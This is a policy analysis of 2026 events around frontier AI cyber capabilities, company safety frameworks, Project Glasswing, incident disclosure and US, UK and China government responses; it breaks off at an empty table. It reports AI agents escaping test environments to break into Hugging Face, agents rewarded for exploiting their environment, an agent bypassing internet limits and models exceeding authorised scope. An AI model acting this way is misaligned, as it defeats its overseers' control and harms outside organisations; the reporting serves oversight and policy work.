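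On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

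OpenAI took 25 days to settle a kind of question that Anthropic had failed to settle in nine months, probably mainly because OpenAI's question was about hacking and Anthropic's was about biology. A computer can run hacking tests repeatedly and check the results at once, while a biology trial has to wait for cells to grow. A trigger for cyberattacks can therefore require much stronger evidence than one for biological weapons without causing as much delay.

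OpenAI began a restricted release on 3 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company limited who could use the strongest cyber tools and added safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It warned that these safeguards might also block ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

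The company also paused some training in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it linked its concern to the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. The pause is only weak evidence against this view, since it was short and a real attack had also prompted it.

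So the framework had consequences, but OpenAI had to work out its response when it already had a model that might be dangerous. Anthropic had likewise defined its nearest level in detail and left the later ones mostly blank. Nobody can list precise safeguards for a system that doesn't exist, but the most dangerous levels probably need the longest preparation, and a company can't prepare a safeguard it hasn't chosen. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough for release.

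### Learning or retreat

Karnofsky replies to critics that revision is how learning works. He says people should judge a change on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is dishonourable. Lovely agrees that a company may update its policy in response to new information, but wants a clear distinction between clarifying a promise and going back on it.

To draw that distinction, it helps to ask whether the company has learned something new since it made the promise, how close the old rule was to taking effect, and whether the new rule still guards against the same danger.

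Anthropic seems to have learned from experience when it decided in October 2024 to run full tests every six months instead of every three. Staff had found that three months left too little time to improve the tests, and the company did not need level 3 safeguards for another seven months.

The change of 14 May 2025 looks more like retreat. About a week before the level 3 security standard first applied to a model, Anthropic dropped the requirement that it prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that a beginner is more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than from a stolen model. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument a year earlier. Karnofsky writes that protection against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, which suggests that feasibility mattered at least as much as the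 risk.

Version 3 is harder to classify. Anthropic had learned from experience that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected, and it says it changed the rule before any model reached the higher levels. But the problem of competition was already known. METR had warned about incautious competitors when it introduced the idea in 2023, and Karnofsky concedes that the lack of regulation was not new either. Under the new policy, Anthropic also responds to part of the same danger by reporting it, whereas under the old one it would have stopped the work.

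The number of revisions is weak evidence of which of these is happening. Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its policy. Karnofsky had asked for faster revision, and this is faster, but a company can loosen a policy as quickly as it can improve one. The direction of the changes over several years is more informative. A company that is learning should sometimes make its policy stricter at a bad time for the company, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

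Companies could make this easier to judge by stating in advance which findings would justify a looser rule and letting an outsider confirm those findings. Anthropic has taken a small step by promising to try not to lower its safety goals simply because it can't meet them. Its board must approve changes to its scaling policy, but no outsider has to. SB 53 may do little to enforce the policy's promises, because Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

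### Filing responses in advance

Even a company that keeps its promises controls only its own response. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and include little about what everyone should do when prevention fails. For example, no framework has a clear trigger for a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but cannot improve itself, and the companies and agencies involved would first discuss that case during the emergency.

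Mengesha draws on experiments in which a group must together contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed, because each expects the others to hold back. AI developers may be in the same position because they disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are, but they could still tell each other what they would do.

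The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with changing members writes a set of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do, and what staff and money they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
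4. Exercises and real incidents lead to new scenarios.

Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers. The developer plans for the cloud provider to close the accounts within an hour, but the provider's plan allows two days to check such requests. Each plan looks sensible on its own, so someone would have to compare them to notice the conflict. Some filings would contain sensitive details, so the registry could publish the scenarios and restrict access to the responses.

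Mengesha suggests that companies with good plans could get lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing resources, while those with poor plans could face more audits. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they did nothing.

The bond is the weakest part of the design because it would recreate the pressure Karnofsky described. While the evidence is ambiguous, a company could keep its money by insisting that the trigger had not been met. It could also avoid the risk of losing the bond by filing a trigger it never expected to reach. An independent party would have to decide when a trigger had been met, and would face the same inconclusive tests as the company.

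Mengesha acknowledges other weaknesses. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios, or companies could pressure it to leave out inconvenient ones. Some companies might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. Competing countries are unlikely to share such plans, so a registry would probably have to start within one country or between close allies.

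A minimal version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular exercises. It would restrict nobody and would be easy to change, so it is better suited to an early, imperfect start than a scheme with bonds and penalties. The exercises would probably be the most useful part. If a company claimed in a filing that it could shut a model down within an hour, an exercise would measure how long it took.

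## How governments and companies responded to the evidence of 2026

Several unplanned events in 2026 tested how companies and governments respond to evidence about AI. In April Anthropic announced a model that was far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the following months the public learned that AI agents running tests had broken into organisations that had no part in those tests. The evidence was now strong, at least for cyberattacks. The remaining delays came mostly from slow responses or from people who had the evidence and did not act on it.

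### A head start for defenders

Anthropic (2026) reported on 7 April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model off general sale and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 organisations whose software much of the world depends on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

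A software flaw helps an attacker only until users install a fix, and a defender with the same model tends to find the same flaws. If defenders get the model months before attackers do, they can fix many of them first. In terms of the response window, holding back the model raises T, the time until serious harm.

Repairing a software flaw takes several steps. The model flags a possible flaw, a person checks that it is real, and someone reports it to the software's maintainers. They write a fix, which users then have to install. By convention, the finder meanwhile keeps the details secret for up to 90 days. AI has made flagging possible flaws very fast and can help write the fix, but people still do much of the rest.

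Large companies got through these steps quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The research group Epoch AI checked public records from 21 notable software organisations and found that the number of serious flaws in June was more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Part of that rise may only be because more people were looking.

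In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

### Repairs could not keep up

Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Alan Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the figures for May. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November, which cover all its Claude models.

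| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that patching rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

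The backlog is probably less alarming than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and it may miss some patches. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude called 91.5% of them serious, while the maintainers called only 51.3% serious. But he also found just 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard claimed 421, so the number of repairs is uncertain too. (He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.)

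The main shortage is of people to fix the flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports to give them more time to design fixes. By contrast, businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this faster pace largely to businesses fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

### How long the head start lasted

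OpenAI caught up with Anthropic quickly. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten runs, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. A one-run difference could easily be chance. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated network had no active defences, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-defended company.

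A month later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic still expected that many other companies would need 6 to 12 months to build comparable models. The first company to do so had needed about three weeks, though the estimate may still prove right for many of the others.

The head start continued after GPT-5.5 because OpenAI and Anthropic both run their models on their own systems, where they can refuse requests and watch for misuse. An open-weight model with the same abilities would permanently remove that protection. In a summer study, UK AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June, was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks. On the study's other type of test, GLM-5.2 was closer to a Claude model from the previous November.

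That is a lag of four to seven months. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent will arrive between August and November 2026. It could arrive later, because AISI described the April models as some of the largest jumps it had seen. But if the usual lag even roughly holds, most of the flaws in the November backlog will still be unfixed when the open-weight equivalent arrives.

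AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have at least become quick at testing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation they completed between those dates. They could work that quickly because they already had staff and tests. Neither government could have stopped a Chinese company from releasing the weights, however bad the results.

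Even so, the restricted release was a good decision. Anthropic lost some sales and had to do a great deal of checking, but the release got hundreds of open-source flaws and thousands of others fixed before most attackers could look for them. It would have achieved more if someone had paid for extra maintainers beforehand.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

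OpenAI had seen warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI's technical report also describes an outage that agents caused in early July. Parts of the company's training had rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

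OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the attack, and halting an evaluation should take hours, but nobody used that time to respond. This is a problem for the view that policy mainly lacks evidence. A simple rule might have been enough, such as one that stops a test after unplanned internet access until a named senior person restarts it.

Outsiders can't say much about why the signs went unheeded. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to review the attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of May and June.

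### How long each step took

The table measures the delay in the Hugging Face case from 13 July, when the attack ended. For the other two cases it uses only the month, so their delays are ranges.

| Event | Step | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July | Hugging Face discloses it, having caught and contained it | 16 July | 3 days |
| | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 7 days |
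| | OpenAI says so publicly | 21 July | 8 days |
| | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 18 August | 5 weeks |
| | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | 26 August | 6 weeks |
| | California and a US senator open investigations | September | 7 to 11 weeks |
| | California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 18 weeks |
| Access to Australia's Medicare, June | The Australian government learns of it | 10 September | 10 to 14 weeks |
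| | Hearing | 6 October | 14 to 18 weeks |
| Anthropic's test breaches, from April | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks |

Hugging Face responded best, reporting the attack to law enforcement and the public within three days, before anyone knew who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI seems to have identified its own agents only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was worse than Hugging Face's.

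Fast disclosure is less accurate. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach traces how Hugging Face revised its account. The first notice mentioned limited internal data, the version of 27 July added customer content, and on 30 July the company corrected its statement about third-party involvement. A rule that requires reports within days should therefore let companies correct them without penalty, because otherwise companies will disclose as little as possible.

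The Medicare case went much more slowly. AI agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not know for most of the winter. A delay like that can arise because nobody noticed the access, which better monitoring would fix, or because somebody noticed and did not pass it on, which a duty to report would fix. Once the government knew, a hearing followed in less than four weeks, so most of the delay came before any official could act.

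Anthropic's Claude models breached other organizations' systems during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest breach to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission. If the Hugging Face attack made Anthropic check its own records, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to disclose sooner.

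### Companies stop, and start again

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and some of those rewards had taught agents to exploit their surroundings. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A larger planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

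In September OpenAI went further and paused all training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run first and had paused the rest by 25 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites.

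Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was probably the most costly of the four decisions, since OpenAI gave up a product launch. It acted on a test result, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company.

OpenAI had become much faster to react. In the spring, models reached the internet and the evaluation continued for weeks. In September, a smaller escape led to a broad pause within five days. OpenAI could do that because it had spent August deciding what to stop and who would stop it.

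But each company decided for itself when to pause, what the pause covered and when it was safe to resume. OpenAI promised to restart only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and no outsider had to agree. The pauses were also short given how fast research was moving. METR assessed Anthropic from August to October and still found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

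### Asking for an extra year or two

In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If institutions can't speed up, the remaining option is to slow AI down. In July, employees of AI companies proposed this in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks for "an extra year or two".

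Amodei's essay proposed three steps: companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Neither promised to train models more slowly. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release is consistent with a proposal for everyone to slow down together, but it probably didn't persuade many sceptics.

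In the first section's worked example, slowing development by a year would change the response window for a new law from −6 months to +6, provided the evidence still arrived on time. But if much of the evidence comes from building and testing new models, slowing development delays it too, and a one-year delay in the evidence would leave the window at −6 months. The extra time is therefore most valuable for work that doesn't need stronger models, such as repairing software, training inspectors, writing laws, and doing safety research whose results carry over to later systems.

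A slowdown with no list of tasks and no budget would mostly postpone the problem. At the rate they managed between May and November, maintainers would fix about 1,200 of the 4,458 outstanding flaws in an extra year, and about half in two years. Hiring more maintainers would help more than waiting longer, and it doesn't require a slowdown.

Rivals are a harder obstacle. GPT-5.5 came within a month of Mythos Preview, so a company that slowed down alone would soon lose its lead and its influence over safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns. Since then one of his executives has sounded more worried. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes an essay of 22 November in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief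 AI officer, opposed a "handover" of society to AI and called for a different course from the "default path". (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

In Washington, the most influential objection to American companies stopping is that Chinese companies might continue. The open-weight models that AISI found four to seven months behind on hacking tasks came from Chinese developers. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones did not, the American lead would disappear, at least in hacking. An agreement that included China would avoid this, but each side would want proof that the other was complying. Among American companies, embedded evaluators could provide some of that proof. Even that would be difficult, since Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give foreign inspectors better access.

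A short delay aimed at one danger therefore looks more realistic than a general two-year slowdown. Project Glasswing was such a delay. It took one company's decision, there was work to do during it, and it did some good even though a rival caught up within weeks.

### What the White House did

The US government's response began with an argument over a voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models. President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order planned for 21 May. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a smaller version without ceremony. It allows companies to submit their most capable models for government review up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed mandatory testing over 90 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive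 order*. The order also creates a clearing house for cybersecurity information. PPC Land (2026) notes that the order closely resembles the mandatory scheme Trump had revoked in January 2025. If he had kept that scheme, the government would have had about 15 months of practice by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

That same month the government acted far more forcefully, using an export-control directive to suspend access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Export controls are an old power meant for weapons and sensitive technology, but they let officials act within three weeks of 9 June, when Anthropic published the models' system card.

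By 4 August the White House had a framework for reviewing new models. It discussed the framework with the main developers but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There may be good reasons to hide the tests, since a developer could otherwise train its models to pass them, but it is harder to justify hiding what happens when a model fails.

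On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. The accord could still matter if an auditor publishes an unfavourable finding or if Congress turns its terms into law. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

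The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger powers. It can demand documents and sue, though such cases often take years. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure could not have prompted it.

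### Talking to China

In late September Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a channel through which each country could alert the other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected a meeting by November. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

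Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported before the meeting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to cover best practices for testing advanced models as well as the incident channel. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting mentioned the agreement.

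An unwritten understanding is weak and does not address the pace of development. The incident channel could be more useful. An AI-run attack that crosses a border looks much like a deliberate one, and for five days after the attack on Hugging Face became public, the company did not know who was responsible. Officials who can call each other while the attacker is still unknown are less likely to retaliate by mistake. The channel would need people on duty at both ends and some agreement about what counts as an incident.

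### The November elections and the next Congress

Congress passed no law on frontier AI before the elections. The evidence had come just as legislators were leaving to campaign. On 10 September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed reports of talks involving Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bipartisan Senate bill. An Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears of losing control of AI had mainly prompted the talks. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the elections as "essentially shut".

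Democrats then won both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Since the question combined the two, some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about rogue agents. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

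The new Congress convenes in January 2027, and its members already have several bills to choose from:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which has bipartisan support, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
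- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.
- **The AI Agent Accountability Act**, from a Republican and a Democratic senator, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier bills, will also be a member, and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

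Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a presidential veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber override it. After the election, Trump wrote that he is "100% in favor" of super intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono thinks the threat of a veto could push Congress towards lighter rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. That is plausible for rules on incident reports and audits, which the companies have partly accepted. A ban on superintelligence has almost no chance of becoming law under Trump.

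National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects hearings and demands for documents to come first, and warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Committees can act sooner because a new majority gains subpoena power in January.

House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. The request is not binding, and its value depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI would have met the deadline for the Hugging Face attack, since it publicly disclosed the attack a day after identifying the agents as its own. If the request had covered the models' unplanned internet access in late May, Congress could have learned of it six weeks before the attack.

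### Which responses bind anyone

| Response | Time taken | Legal basis | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Up to 3 weeks after their system card | Existing export controls | Anthropic |
| EU questions about the summer's incidents | 17 weeks after the Hugging Face attack | AI Act | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California's lawsuit | 18 weeks after the attack | Existing state law | OpenAI, if the state wins |
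| White House review framework | 17 weeks after the Mythos announcement | None that binds companies | Nobody |
| White House accord | 11 weeks after the attack | None | Nobody |
| Federal law on frontier models | At least 25 weeks after the attack | Congress has passed none | Nobody yet |

Every binding response used a law that existed before the evidence arrived, but having a law did not guarantee a fast response. The EU had powers written for this purpose, yet it took longer to question the companies about the attack than the White House took to agree an accord with them. Part of the difference is that the accord imposed no obligations and the EU's officials were still new to their powers.

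Officials could impose the export controls quickly because they did not need approval from a court or a legislature. That same freedom is a reason not to rely on the controls, since companies cannot easily predict when the government will use them, and a president could use them to punish a developer for political reasons. They are also poorly suited to the problem because they govern who may receive a technology, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside their developer's own tests. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would cover internal use, but someone in the Commerce Department would have to learn of the danger in time and be able to judge whether it was imminent.

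## Building government capacity before deciding what to regulate

Every government that imposed a binding requirement on an AI company in 2026 used a power it already had. Three months before the attack on Hugging Face, Winter and Bullock (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed in *Radical Optionality* that governments concentrate on building up such powers and the staff to use them. They advise governments to avoid restrictive rules on AI for now and to spend heavily on the ability to regulate well later.

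### From long lead times to early spending

The argument has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
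4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock address readers who already accept the first premise, and they don't defend it. The second premise is their reason for delaying detailed rules. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

Building capacity is urgent because it can take longer than the warning a government gets. Suppose a competent agency takes three years to build and a danger becomes obvious one year before it does serious harm. A government that waits until then will get its agency two years too late. If it starts today, the agency will be ready for any danger more than three years away. The money may be wasted, but the government doesn't have to guess which danger will come.

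The slow start of the EU's AI Office supports this premise. But the premise also implies that even starting today could be too late, as it would be if capacity takes three years to build and the danger is two years away.

### What a 5% chance can justify

The word "radical" refers to how much governments should invest. Winter and Bullock think there should be almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital governments put into these preparations, as long as the measures don't hold back innovation. They argue that even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over.

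Whether a programme is worth its cost depends on how large its impact would be. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of working. It breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to be worth $2 trillion. If $100 trillion is at stake in the transition to transformative AI, the programme breaks even if success improves the outcome by 0.002%, which is easy to believe. A $100 billion programme with the same odds would need to improve it by 2%, which is much harder to believe.

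A programme can also backfire. If the $100 million programme has a 4% chance of doing as much harm as success would do good, the net chance of benefit is only 1%, and success must be worth $10 billion for the programme to break even.

Even perfect preparation is worth only a limited amount. In the first section's example, a government whose late response never fails still loses 2 on average, compared with 10 if it commits now, so that ability is worth at most 8. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point that arguments from catastrophe, if taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

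Political capital is the weakest item on the list. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. A legislature that passes so few laws can't assume that each one takes almost no political capital, even if it has plenty of money.

These objections matter little at current budgets, which are so small that a much weaker version of the argument would justify multiplying them.

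### How each measure keeps a choice open

**Reporting duties** give officials the information to write a sensible rule, and practice in handling trade secrets before an emergency. Winter and Bullock distinguish between publishing information, which lets outsiders check it, and reporting it privately to an agency, which allows more detail. They would prefer that private reports go to the federal government, because most states lack the means to process them securely. The burden on companies can be very small. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. The government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. Once such duties exist, the next step would be independent audits.

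**Whistleblower protection** helps the government learn what companies leave out of their reports. Much of it applies only when an employee reports a breach of the law, but a company in a lightly regulated field can create a serious danger without breaking the law. Winter and Bullock think Anthropic could probably have legally released Claude Mythos Preview to the public without warning. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken the law. American railway workers already have a similar protection.

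**Government testing** lets officials find out for themselves what a model can do, so they could restrict one dangerous model instead of all models. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the US testing centre a permanent legal basis and more money. In June a House committee advanced a bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

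**Securing model weights** preserves the choice not to release a model. If a foreign government has already stolen a copy, delaying the release no longer keeps that government from having the model. The proposal would create voluntary federal standards that companies would have to meet to win government grants and contracts.

**Definitions that an agency can update** keep a law applied to the right models. The essay's examples of fixed definitions include SB 1047's $100 million threshold, which DeepSeek made obsolete within months, and the EU AI Act's focus on models. But flexibility has a political downside. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had no cost threshold, and legislators probably added it to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them.

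Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure because all the others need people who understand AI systems. They want governments to employ more experts than current rules require, so that some are free when a crisis comes. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists the US government could call on in an emergency.

### Two testing institutes

The US government's AI testing centre, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that is about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests AI. This would put the British figure at roughly $80 million. Bullock (2026) mentions that Meta has offered individual researchers pay packages of at least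 $1 billion, each of which would fund the US centre for at least a century.

The gap is about to widen, because the British government announced another £120 million (about $160 million) for the institute in its October Budget. Spread over three years, this would raise the annual budget by about two-thirds. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the package includes at least £415 million in total for AI security.

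The timing of Britain's funding package supports Winter and Bullock's complaint that governments prepare late. The Straits Times reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government announced the package after the summer's incidents, and two days after governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Britain at least had an institute to expand, whereas a new unit would have had to recruit its staff first.

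The US centre has weakened. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the job permanently since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Winter and Bullock write mostly about how long capacity takes to build, but the US centre lost much of its capacity in about half a year. A government that wants to keep its options open has to keep funding and protecting this capacity after the initial interest fades.

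### The proposed ban on state AI laws

Governments can also lose options while they wait, as US states nearly did in 2025. The House's version of a large budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. The final version of this moratorium would have lasted five years, exempted some laws, and applied only to states that accepted certain broadband funds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

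Like the moratorium's supporters, Winter and Bullock want to prevent premature regulation. But they opposed the moratorium because Congress would probably never have repealed it or passed its own rules, which could have left the country with no state or federal AI rules until 2035. They add that Congress had never before overridden state laws on an emerging technology without first deciding how to regulate it.

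Industry has a reasonable complaint about inconsistent state rules. The CCIA, a technology trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association estimates that a single national standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but this depends on its own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. Winter and Bullock call the burden on frontier development "almost purely hypothetical", since few of these laws affect it.

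State laws are also easier to correct. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. The privacy group EPIC complains that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. Whether or not the new law is better, a single legislature was able to make the change in two years.

The White House and members of Congress have kept trying to override state AI laws. The table draws partly on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

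| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
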